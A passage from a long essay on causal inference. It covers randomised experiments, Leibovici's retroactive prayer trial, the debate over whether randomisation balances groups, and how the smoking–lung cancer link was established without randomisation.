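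Fisher's test doesn't need this assumption. The lady compares the cups with one another, so the way one cup tastes may well affect what she thinks of the next. But the hypothesis under test is that the order of pouring affects none of her judgements, and if that is true, the way one cup was poured doesn't affect her judgement of any other.

### No causes in, no causes out

All these assumptions are claims about causes. In 1989 Cartwright summed up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that nobody can derive a causal conclusion without a causal premise.

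Cartwright applies this to trials in her 2009 article. She calls a trial ideal if every other factor that could make the treatment and recovery go together is equally common in both groups. If more of the treated patients recover, recovery must be more probable with the treatment than without it for some combination of those other factors. Cartwright adds the principle that correlations have causal explanations. Since the design has excluded every other explanation, the treatment must cause recovery in at least some patients. Researchers need not know what the other factors are, which is the great advantage of a trial over a comparison of patients' records. But both the definition of an ideal trial and the principle are stated in terms of causes.

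Pearl goes further and holds that the causal model justifies the experiment. He writes in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* that a randomised trial "earns its legitimacy by mimicking the do-operator, not the other way around". In the third graph of the lawn, the gardener turns on the sprinkler and dyes the grass. If a coin toss sets the sprinkler each morning instead, the arrow from the gardener to the sprinkler disappears, but the one from the gardener to the grass remains. The gardener still comes on 30% of days, so the grass is green on 51% of days whether the sprinkler is on or off. That is the probability under do(sprinkler on), whereas in the old records the grass was green every time the sprinkler was on. We can use the graph to explain why the coin gives the right answer and the records do not.

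This is a good explanation, but a person can trust random assignment without accepting all of the theory behind the graph. Some advocates of graphical methods have said that randomised experiments rest on the causal Markov condition, and Cartwright, in *Causation*, denies it. Suppose a machine works 80% of the times it is switched on, making both a product and a waste gas when it works and neither when it fails. This violates the condition, because the product and the gas remain correlated even given their only direct cause, the machine being switched on. Yet an experimenter who switched the machine on and off at random would still find the correct effect on each.

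A defender of experiments can accept the slogan and deny that it undermines them. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, replying to Pearl's essay online, called it a truism that methods for studying a subject need assumptions about it, as methods in particle physics do. A better reply compares the assumptions with the conclusion. Most of the assumptions rule out causal links: the cards affect the barley only by determining where the fertiliser goes, and nothing affects both the cards and the barley. The conclusion is that the fertiliser raises yields by a certain amount. People who do not know whether the fertiliser works can still have excellent reasons to believe that the cards have no other effect on the barley.

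They can also test those assumptions, which are therefore substantive and need not be taken on faith. An experimenter could shuffle the cards, label the plots "treated" and "untreated", give all of them the same fertiliser, and see whether the two groups differ more often than chance predicts.

Cartwright would answer that some experiments have better-supported assumptions than others, and that the assumptions of an observational study are sometimes just as good. She is right, and this limits the defence. In the tea test, only a few minutes pass between pouring and tasting, and little can intervene, so the causal premises seem far more secure than the lady's claim. But a trial of a social programme may last for years, and people in the trial usually know whether they are in the programme, so someone has to investigate what happened to each group along the way.

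### What counts as random enough

Fisher's argument requires a device that produces each assignment with a known probability and whose causes have nothing to do with the outcome. The probabilities need not be equal if the analysis allows for them. The device can be a shuffled pack of cards, which obeys the laws of mechanics, or a printed table of random numbers, which never change, because the assignment does not have to be uncaused.

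Alternation does not meet this standard. If the cups alternated between milk-first and tea-first, only two orders would be possible, and a lady who suspected the pattern would have an even chance of a perfect score. According to Matthews (2026), Donald Mainland, an early advocate of randomised trials in medicine, objected that giving a treatment to every other patient "may, or may not, clear an experiment of bias", and would permit manipulation in any case. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug can wait for a healthier one.

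The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow had already considered what a subject might guess. They tested whether people could feel small changes in a one-kilogram weight, and used shuffled cards to decide whether each change was an increase or a decrease. Chance sometimes produced long runs of increases or decreases, which might confuse the subject. According to *The origin of randomization*, they kept the runs anyway, because a subject who knew that long runs never happened could have used that knowledge to guess.

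More randomness is not always better, however. Fisher considers tossing a coin for each cup, which would reduce the chance of a perfect score by guessing to 1 in 256. Even one mistake would then be tolerable, since a guesser would make at most one in only 9 cases out of 256. But he prefers four cups of each kind, because the coin would occasionally make all eight the same and leave the lady nothing to compare.

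Randomising also matters to people who did not see the experiment. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, describes it as a guarantee to the scientific community that the investigator has not used private knowledge of the subjects to improve the results. If the investigator picked the groups by hand, readers would have to trust that the choice was fair.

The existence of suitable randomizing devices is a fact about the world, not a truth of logic. Papineau (2025) explains the success of causal inference by laws whose outside causes are independent of one another. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, argue that people's methods for finding causes exploit features of the actual world and shouldn't be expected to work in a world without them. If every card, coin and die were tied to the growth of barley, Fisher's procedure would fail. There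 is plenty of evidence against such a connection, including the steady profits that casinos make from dice without taking harvests into account.

### Experiments that need no shuffle

Many laboratory scientists establish causes without randomising, and the four plots show how this is possible. If every plot yielded 5 without fertiliser and 7 with it, all six estimates would be exactly 2, no matter who chose which plots to fertilise, or why.

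Baetu argues that basic biomedical research works this way. Biologists breed genetically similar animals, grow cells from a single clone, and bring the cells to the same stage of their cycle. They treat one batch, leave a similar batch alone, and run the two side by side so that a change in the room affects both. If the batches were alike at the start and only one thing then differed between them, that thing explains any difference at the end. This is Mill's method of difference, and it requires no calculation of chances.

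Baetu uses the example of a disease to show how much the strength of evidence depends on the uniformity of patients' outcomes. If everyone with the disease dies within two years, the recovery of a single treated patient is strong evidence for the treatment. If 80% recover without treatment, two treated patients will both recover 64% of the time even if the treatment is useless. Twenty treated patients would all recover only about 1% of the time, so a large enough group can make up for the variation.

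Even with uniform samples, experimenters need to check what else they changed along with the treatment. A biologist who gently shakes a dish of cells while adding a virus has changed two things. The usual solution is to shake the untreated dish as well. Like a placebo, this separates the effect of the treatment from the effects of giving it.

Uniformity is also a substantive assumption, and biologists can test it by leaving several batches untreated and seeing whether they develop alike. Patients, pupils and fields would usually fail such a test. A trial can still use them, because its statistics can be valid even when the groups differ, as Senn (2020) argues in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*. Baetu thinks the main reason to randomise is to stop anyone from steering certain patients towards the treatment, which can bias the result only if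 the patients differ.

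## A trial of prayer said years after the illness: what random assignment leaves open

An experiment can satisfy every assumption behind random assignment and still produce a result that almost nobody believes. Leonard Leibovici, an Israeli physician, described one in *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients* (2001), published in the Christmas issue of the BMJ, a British medical journal that prints light-hearted research each December. He tested whether prayer could help people who had been ill years before anyone prayed for them.

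The patients were all 3,393 adults found to have a bloodstream infection at one hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, long after they had gone home or died, Leibovici used a random number generator to divide them into two groups, and a coin toss decided which group would receive prayer. Someone with a list of that group's first names then said a short prayer for their recovery.

| | Prayer group | Control group | P value |
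|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,691 | 1,702 | |
| Died in hospital | 28.1% | 30.2% | 0.4 |
| Median stay | 7 days | 8 days | 0.01 |
| Upper quartile of stay | 13 days | 16 days | |
| Longest stay | 165 days | 320 days | |
| Median duration of fever | 2 days | 2 days | 0.04 |
| Upper quartile of fever | 4 days | 5 days | |

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The published P value for deaths does not match the counts of 475 and 514, which give about 0.18, but neither value is significant by the usual 5% standard. The differences in hospital stay and fever are significant.

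A few very long stays in the control group can't explain the result, although Hettiaratchy and Hemsley suggested in a letter printed in *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer* (2002) that such stays had skewed it. Leibovici used a test that ranks patients by length of stay and ignores the size of the differences between stays, so the patient who stayed 320 days counted no more than one who stayed 166.

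### A nearly perfect experiment

The usual worries about a trial hardly arise here. Nobody in the hospital knew that a trial would take place, so doctors could not treat the prayer group differently and patients could not feel encouraged. No infection could break out in one group's ward after the assignment and spoil the comparison. Leibovici regretted only that the design also prevented him from obtaining the patients' consent.

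The remaining explanations are prayer and chance. In an ordinary trial, the experimenter hopes to refute Fisher's hypothesis that each patient would have had the same outcome in either group. In July 2000 the outcomes were already in the hospital's files, so the hypothesis was true unless a prayer could change the past. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) argue in *Divine intervention?* that the randomisation merely divided the living and the dead into two groups, and that everyone already knew any difference between the groups was random.

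Anyone with the files could randomly split the patients into two groups again, without any prayer. About one split in a hundred would produce a difference in hospital stay with a P value of 0.01 or less, and 69 splits would give an even chance of at least one such result. Nothing suggests that Leibovici tried more than one split. But he compared three outcomes, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.01 was about 3%.

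### What Leibovici meant to show

Two years earlier, *Alternative (complementary) medicine* (Leibovici, 1999) had compared alternative medicine to a cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest. The chick begs so loudly that the warblers feed it, although it doesn't look like one of their own. Leibovici thought that doctors make the same mistake when they attend only to trial results, and that they also need a "deep model" of the physical world to judge which treatments are worth testing. On this view, they should not test a practice on people if it does not fit even at the model's far fringes.

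The prayer trial was a strong signal of this kind. Jørgensen and colleagues quote Leibovici's later comment that such a trial cannot really change an "infinitesimally low" probability and that nobody should perform it, which made the article a "non-study".

Many doctors rely on Cochrane reviews, which summarize medical evidence. One published in 2007 still included the trial among ten trials of prayer. The trial carried 75% of the weight in the analysis of deaths and helped make the combined effect statistically significant. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the reviewers did not mention that the prayer came years after the outcomes.

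Brian Olshansky and Larry Dossey defended the result in the BMJ's Christmas issue of 2003. They pointed to other trials of prayer at a distance and suggested that quantum physics might allow a prayer to affect the past. The appeal to quantum physics is weak. Bodies and even single cells contain so many particles that their collective behaviour shows no quantum effects of the required kind, and nobody has proposed how a prayer would select certain patients' bacteria in 1993.

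Some physicists take backward causation seriously for individual particles. Argaman (2018), in *A Lenient Causal Arrow of Time?*, reviews simple models in which later events influence earlier ones, and proposes a less strict rule about the order of cause and effect. But the rule would still apply to information available on a large scale, such as the date a patient left hospital.

Another argument is that most of the basic laws of physics work equally well in either direction of time. *Future directions in precognition research* makes this point in defence of research on whether people can sense the future. But a law that permits a process to run backwards does not provide a way to make it do so. The laws that govern billiard balls also work in both directions, yet practising today does not improve the shot a player made yesterday.

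### How far a P value of 0.01 should move anyone

A P value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 99% chance that prayer works. To find that probability, we also need to know how plausible the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the result is if the treatment works than if it does not. A standard bound shows how large it can be. If prayer does nothing, the P value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. If prayer works, small P values are more common, and we can represent this by the density a × pᵃ⁻¹, where a is between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the more the P values crowd towards zero. At any p below about 0.37, the value of a that makes the density highest is −1/ln p, and the density is then

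1 / (−e × p × ln p).

For p = 0.01, this is 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605), so the result multiplies the odds by at most about 8.

| Odds before the trial | Highest odds after it | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 44% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 8 to 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

The first row might describe a new drug that closely resembles one already known to work, and the last might describe retroactive prayer. Nobody can calculate the odds of one in a million precisely, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, and it does not depend much on the bound either. Someone who looked at the data first and then picked the best-fitting effect size could get a Bayes factor of about 28, and the probability would still be under 0.003%.

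The same reasoning applies in ordinary medicine. *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* describes a British trial that compared five courses of chemotherapy with four for a form of leukaemia. In an early analysis, the odds of death were 53% lower with the fifth course (P = 0.003). The committee monitoring the trial thought this effect too large to be clinically possible and let the trial continue. By the end, the two groups had done equally well. If the committee had relied only on the P value, later patients might have had an extra course of chemotherapy without benefit.

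Enough evidence can overcome a low prior probability. Seven independent trials with P values of 0.01, all favouring prayer, could multiply the odds by 8⁷, or about two million, which would overcome odds of a million to one against. But the Bayes factor compares prayer only with chance, not with error or fraud. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a trial of prayer for women having fertility treatment, in which 50% of the prayer group became pregnant, compared with 26% of the others, with a P value of 0.001. One of its authors later went to prison after years of fraud. Mistakes and dishonesty are far more common than one in a million, so seven impressive trials from the same source would mostly be evidence that the source was mistaken or dishonest.

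The first independent repetition did not reproduce Leibovici's result. In *Effect of Remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcome in trauma patients*, Starr, Frawley and colleagues (2004) used the records of 33,473 patients at an American trauma centre, about ten times as many as Leibovici. The median stay was two days in both groups, and 4.6% of each group died. The study had a 99% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the death rate.

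### Whether it is faith to say that causes come first

A defender of the prayer trial could reply that the low prior is only a prejudice. People who assume that causes precede their effects will explain away every experiment that suggests otherwise, then call their assumption well supported. The psychologist Schwarzkopf, quoted in *Future directions in precognition research*, objects that influence from the future would undermine "over a century of experimental research" that took the usual order for granted, but assuming that order does not confirm it.

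However, much of that research could have produced evidence that treatments affect the past. Before a trial starts, researchers usually record the patients' age, blood pressure and so on, and later compare the groups on these measurements. If treatments could affect the past, a drug that lowers blood pressure might also lower the readings taken the week before the first dose, and the groups would differ at the start more often than chance predicts. People have had countless opportunities to notice such patterns, in medicine and outside it, but cooks, for example, don't find that soup was already salty an hour before they salted it.

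Leibovici's argument assumes that causes come before their effects. He compared the groups on 16 characteristics, including septic shock and the source of the infection, found no significant differences, and concluded that the randomisation had worked. But if a later prayer could shorten a fever in 1993, it could presumably also have prevented septic shock that year. The similarity of the groups would then not be evidence that the randomisation had worked, since the prayer might have made them similar. Without the rule that causes come first, researchers cannot separate a patient's condition before treatment from the result of the treatment, so they cannot interpret a trial in the usual way.

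Researchers can also test for backward influence directly. *Feeling the future* combines 90 experiments on whether people can anticipate random events, and argues that the laws of physics leave room for such an ability. Many small studies can add up to an impressive total if researchers publish only the successes or choose their analysis after seeing the data. One remedy is to fix the analysis beforehand, as *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* did when it tested one of these claims in several laboratories. Such tests would be pointless if rejecting backward causation were an article of faith.

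The claim that causes precede their effects is best seen as a substantive assumption with an enormous amount of evidence behind it. Applying that evidence to a new case relies on induction, as every prediction does. "Faith" better describes some of the arguments on the other side. The Cochrane reviewers wrote that a caring God may not wish to prolong suffering, so death might be a good outcome of prayer. If both recovery and death count as success, no trial could count against prayer.

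### Whether the groups have to be balanced

The prayer trial also helps with a long dispute about what randomising achieves. Textbooks often say that it balances the groups on every factor that might affect the outcome, including those nobody has thought of. The philosopher John Worrall disagreed in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002). He argued that because there are indefinitely many factors, the probability that at least one is unbalanced "might for all anyone knows be high", even if each is unlikely to be. With a hundred independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, the probability of at least one serious imbalance is 99.4%.

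Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, replied that researchers are interested in only one variable, the outcome, and not in indefinitely many. A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and that without treatment their hospital stays vary with a standard deviation of 10 days, which is a variance of 100. Suppose also that k independent and equally important factors produce this variation. Each factor then accounts for a variance of 100/k among patients, and contributes

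100/k × (1/100 + 1/100) = 2/k

to the variance of the difference between the two groups' averages. Adding up all k factors gives 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 days, whether there is one factor or a thousand. With a thousand factors, about fifty would be significantly unbalanced by the 5% standard, but each would matter very little and many would cancel out.

Researchers can estimate the total variation without knowing what the factors are, because they can see how much the stays vary within each group. The P value and the margin of error already allow for imbalances of the size that this variation makes likely. Senn (2013), in *Indefinite irrelevance*, adds that the standard calculation would be wrong if the factors were all balanced. In a cross-over trial, for example, each patient takes both treatments at different times, so differences between patients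 cannot affect the comparison. An analysis that still allows for those differences gives a margin of error that is too wide.

The kind of imbalance Worrall worried about occurred in Leibovici's trial. The prayer did nothing, so the control group must have contained more patients who were going to stay a long time anyway. All the patients' illnesses were over before the assignment, so length of stay was itself one of the background factors on which the groups happened to differ. But Senn's reply also holds, because a P value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in one shuffle out of a hundred. Neither point shows that random assignment failed.

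Researchers who know that one group is older should allow for age in their analysis, but the mere possibility of unknown imbalances does not invalidate the stated error. A game with two dice, similar to one in Senn's (2012) *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, illustrates why. The chance that the dice will total at least ten is 1 in 6. If a player sees that the first die shows a six, the chance becomes 1 in 2, and if it shows a one, the chance is zero. A player who has not seen the first die is still right to say 1 in 6, even if it has already landed. To deal with known factors beforehand, Starr and colleagues sorted the patients by age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and severity of injury, then randomised within each subgroup.

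The later exchange is partly about the word "balance". Martinez and Teira (2022) took Worrall to mean balance in Mill's sense, with every background factor equal in the two groups. They agreed that randomising does not guarantee this, but argued that neither of the main schools of statistics needs it. Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference* (2024), thinks they conceded too much. He argues that randomising does balance the factors "in the statistical sense", because their combined influence is probably similar in the two groups and researchers can calculate how unlikely a large difference is. He compares this to tossing a fair coin four times. Exactly two heads come up in only 6 of the 16 possible sequences, and all four tosses match in 2 of the 16, but this is no reason to call the coin unfair.

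Maziarz's definition seems the most useful of these because it describes what a reader of a trial needs to know. It doesn't completely remove the disagreement, because the calculated probability describes all the assignments the random number generator might have produced, while a doctor wants to know about the one it produced. In *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, a paper for a discussion meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, Senn (2026) says that the defenders who appeal to the long run and the critics who call it irrelevant to the case in hand are both right in a sense, and looks for a practical compromise. The dice example suggests one possible compromise, which is to use whatever is known about the actual groups and rely on random assignment for the rest.

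### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

People reject the prayer result because they cannot see how it could be true, not because they found an imbalance in the data. Some philosophers have turned this reaction into a general requirement. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism connects them.

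To meet this requirement, researchers have to show only that a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail, as Williamson explains in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019). The word "normally" allows exceptions, such as cases where the cause is an absence. If a patient's heart stops because nobody treated them, no physical process leads from the missing treatment to the heart.

Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. The largest study found that people who spent the most time on calls had higher rates of certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. The International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed the research, judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak, and considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. It did not accept that phones cause cancer, but it did not rule it out.

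Williamson therefore disagrees with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks kinds of evidence and usually puts reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom. One ranking used for teaching places animal and test-tube research below expert opinion. Supporters can point out that doctors have often found treatments before understanding how they worked. James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, although he knew nothing of vitamin C. Leibovici uses this example to excuse his article's lack of a mechanism.

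The comparison fails because lacking evidence of a mechanism is different from having evidence that there can't be one. Turner (2017) draws this distinction in a discussion of homeopathy in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position*. Lind did not know how lemons worked, but nothing he knew made it unlikely that food could affect health. Any mechanism for retroactive prayer would have to run from the present to the past. Turner notes that Jeremy Howick, who generally defends the low ranking of mechanisms, also thinks the reasoning against Leibovici's hypothesis was of high quality.

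Part of the disagreement may come from using "causation" for two ideas. Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, distinguish causation as a physical process that connects two events from causation as one event making a difference to another. They illustrate the first idea with equations for foxes and squirrels, in which separate terms represent births, deaths and the squirrels that foxes eat. Explaining how foxes keep down the number of squirrels requires those terms. But a landowner could find out whether removing the foxes would increase the number of squirrels by removing them from a randomly chosen half of a large set of woods.

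Causal models make claims like the landowner's, and those claims don't separately require a mechanism. Williamson himself lists randomised trials among the sources of evidence for mechanisms, so a large trial that others have repeated can show that some mechanism exists even if nobody can describe it. Knowledge of mechanisms still affects how plausible a claim is before the trial, and therefore how much evidence it needs. Such knowledge matters more when nobody has randomised. Good random assignment leaves chance as the main rival explanation, and repeating the trial can address that. Repeating a survey of phone users may only repeat its bias, so researchers need some other way to tell whether the phones are responsible.

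## Smoking and lung cancer: a causal conclusion reached without randomisation

No experiment has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, yet hardly anyone now doubts that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers reached this conclusion in the 1950s from hospital interviews and surveys, over the objections of Ronald Fisher, a leading advocate of randomised experiments. Fisher suspected that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. Data on smoking and cancer alone could not rule this out, but other evidence could count against it, and much of the argument was about how strong the gene's effects would have to be to explain the association.

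### What Doll and Hill found

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some people blamed air pollution and others tobacco. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. They matched each lung cancer patient with a patient of the same sex and five-year age group, nearly always in the same hospital.

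| | Lung cancer | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked 25 or more a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| Smokers who said they inhaled | 61.6% | 67.2% |

The cancer group had 647 men who smoked and 2 who did not, while the other group had 622 and 27. The odds that a man was a smoker were therefore about 14 times higher in the cancer group. When a disease is rare, this odds ratio is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk. The estimate is imprecise because the cancer group included only two non-smokers.

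The interviewers almost always knew who had lung cancer and might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. But they also interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have the disease. Only 8% of these smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the patients who really had lung cancer and 10% of all the others. If harder questioning had produced the difference, the 209 should have reported smoking about as much as the lung cancer patients.

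Doll and Hill concluded that the association was real, but added that this did not necessarily mean smoking caused the cancer. Cancer might lead people to smoke, or something else might cause both.

In later studies, researchers asked healthy people about their smoking and then recorded who died. Doll and Hill did this with British doctors and found yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. Doctors who had quit had a lower risk than those who still smoked, especially if they had quit at least ten years earlier. Abraham Lilienfeld reported in *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article for *The Nation*, that an American study of 187,783 men found 12.8 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years among non-smokers and 127.2 among cigarette smokers.

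### Fisher's objections

By 1958, the results of nineteen investigations had agreed with Doll and Hill's. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) called these studies "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". He wrote that random assignment would rule out both reverse causation and a common cause "at a blow", but it would require forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher accepted that nobody could run such an experiment and did not blame the researchers for its absence, but he thought reverse causation and a common cause therefore remained possible explanations.

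One alternative explanation was that the early stages of cancer cause smoking. A precancerous lung may be slightly inflamed for fifteen years before anyone notices, and people who feel some irritation often light a cigarette. This explanation fits the records badly, because 44% of the smokers among Doll and Hill's cancer patients had smoked for at least forty years.

Fisher preferred the genetic explanation. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer and which kinds they get, so he reasoned that any genetic difference between smokers and non-smokers could also produce a difference in cancer. He thought such a difference likely, since some men take to a pipe and never want a cigarette "because they are made that way". In a letter to *Nature* that year, he gave some evidence from German twins. About a quarter of the identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared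 with about half of the fraternal pairs.

Fisher put most weight on the figures on inhaling. Heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers, and they also had more cancer. There should therefore have been more inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling did no harm, but there were slightly fewer. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex, but there was still no surplus of inhalers. This was puzzling, but Fisher's theory did not explain it either. If a gene produced both heavy smoking and cancer, the cancer patients would still include more heavy smokers, and so more inhalers.

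### How common a hidden cause would have to be

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) gave the best reply to the gene hypothesis. They argued that the difference in risk was too large for a hidden common cause to explain.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor X explains the whole association. People with X get lung cancer with probability a, and people without it with the smaller probability b. A share p of smokers have X, and a share q of non-smokers. Then

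risk among smokers = b + p(a − b)

risk among non-smokers = b + q(a − b).

If b is zero, the ratio of the first risk to the second is p/q. If b is more than zero, both risks include the same extra amount, which brings their ratio closer to 1. So the ratio cannot be greater than p/q. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

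X must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, because smokers' risk cannot be higher than a and non-smokers' risk cannot be lower than b. These are minimums. If X multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers had it, 87% of smokers would need to have it, which is 17 times the proportion among non-smokers.

The risk for heavy smokers is even harder to explain by a gene. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that their risk was about sixty times that of non-smokers. A gene that explained this could be present in at most one non-smoker in sixty, even if every heavy smoker had it. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had been able to suggest such a factor and that finding one looked very unlikely.

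The algebra also holds if X is a combination of traits rather than a single gene. At least one combination must then be nine times as common among smokers, but each trait in it could differ less between smokers and non-smokers. For example, two unrelated traits that are each three times as common among smokers will occur together nine times as often. The bound is therefore much more useful for ruling out any particular gene than for ruling out a whole genetic make-up.

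It also applies only to hidden causes, not to mistakes in choosing whom to study. The American statistician Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies that followed people over time might have recruited unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues replied that such an advantage should fade over the years, whereas the association was stronger later in the study.

### What later evidence added

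Identical twins have essentially the same genes, so comparing them tests all genes at once, including combinations. If genes explained the association, a twin who smoked would be no more likely to get lung cancer than an identical twin who did not. *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (Hjelmborg et al., 2017) followed more than 100,000 Nordic twins for decades. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times as high. The confidence interval was wide, from 2.1 to 14, but it excluded 1, which would mean equal rates. The study also found that genes affect the risk of lung cancer, so part of Fisher's theory was right.

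He was also right that some genes are connected with both smoking and cancer. *A variant associated with nicotine dependence, lung cancer and peripheral arterial disease* (Thorgeirsson et al., 2008) reports a common variant whose carriers smoke slightly more and have about 30% higher odds of lung cancer per copy. That increase is far too small to explain a ninefold risk.

Twins who differ in smoking may also differ in other ways, such as their jobs or friends, and random assignment would balance those differences on average. Researchers cannot make people smoke, but they can randomly offer smokers help with quitting. *The Effects of a Smoking Cessation Intervention on 14.5-Year Mortality* (Anthonisen et al., 2005) reports on 5,887 smokers with mild lung damage who were randomly assigned to an intensive quitting programme or ordinary care. After five years, 22% of the programme group had quit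 and stayed off cigarettes, compared with 5% of the others. Over about fourteen years, 8.8 people per thousand died each year in the programme group and 10.4 in the other group (P = 0.03).

The trial is good evidence that helping smokers to quit prolongs their lives, but weaker evidence about lung cancer. The difference in lung cancer deaths alone was not significant. If quitting halved a smoker's risk, the programme would reduce the group's risk by only about 9%, because most people in it went on smoking, and a trial with a few hundred lung cancer deaths will usually miss an effect of that size. The trial also randomised the programme rather than smoking itself, so it is evidence about the effect of smoking only if the programme did not improve people's health in some other way.

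The history of the disease also counts against a purely genetic explanation. A population's genes hardly change in 25 years, so they cannot account for a fifteenfold rise in deaths. Fisher attributed the rise to better diagnosis and the growth of cities, and pointed out that lung cancer was increasing faster in men although women's smoking had increased more. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women had taken up cigarettes later. Their death rates from the disease later rose steeply, and in 1987 lung cancer overtook breast cancer as a cause of death among American women.

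### Two models that fit the same data

All of this evidence came from outside the original comparison of smokers with non-smokers. An example with simpler numbers shows why it had to. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer.

In one model, smoking causes lung cancer, and people take it up for reasons unrelated to their health. In the other, smoking is harmless, but half the population has a gene that makes them smoke and gives them a 9% risk of lung cancer. The other half don't smoke and have a 1% risk. If everyone in the second model were made to smoke, half would still have a 9% risk and half a 1% risk, for an average of 5%.

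| | Smoking causes cancer | A gene causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among people who smoke | 9% | 9% |
| Risk among people who do not | 1% | 1% |
| Risk if everyone were made to smoke | 9% | 5% |
| Risk if nobody were allowed to smoke | 1% | 5% |

As with the lawn, a longer record would not help anyone choose between these models.

The gene in this example is implausibly powerful, since it completely determines who smokes. A weaker gene would also fit the data. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had it, and 10% of carriers and nobody else got cancer, the risks would again be 9% and 1%. This gene is nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which is the minimum that Cornfield's bound allows. The bound therefore rules out some gene models but not all of them.

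The data also allow many other answers. If everyone were made to smoke, the half who already smoke would presumably still have a 9% risk. The survey doesn't show how smoking would affect the other half, so their risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average risk for the whole population could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% to 54.5%.

Further assumptions can reduce this range to a single number. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, describe a well-known example. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. Suppose also that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, with these invented risks of cancer:

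| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% | 5% |
| Non-smokers | 3% | 0.5% |

These figures again give overall risks of 9% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers. Among smokers, the gene is equally common in people with and without tar, so any difference in cancer between them must come from the tar. The same is true among non-smokers. If everyone had tar, the risk would therefore be the average of 10% and 3%, or 6.5%, and if nobody had it, the risk would be the average of 5% and 0.5%, or 2.75%. Making everyone smoke would give 80% of them tar, and the risk would be

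0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 2.75% = 5.75%.

If nobody smoked, the same calculation would give 3.5%. On these figures, smoking would cause some of the cancer and the gene would account for the rest. Mossé and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as deduction, in which the conclusion follows from the data and the assumptions. But the assumptions may be false. Smoking might also cause cancer other than through tar, or the gene might affect how well the lungs clear tar.

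### How general the problem is

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the smoking example is typical. It distinguishes observational, interventional and counterfactual questions, in increasing order of difficulty. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to the same people under different circumstances, such as whether a smoker with lung cancer would have avoided it by never smoking. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that answers to the simpler questions almost never determine all the answers to the harder ones.

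For every causal model, without exception, there is another that produces the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the variables in the first model are correlated, a model in which a single hidden variable controls all of them can reproduce every correlation. In that second model, none of the original variables affects any other, so intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged. The hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer is a model of this kind.

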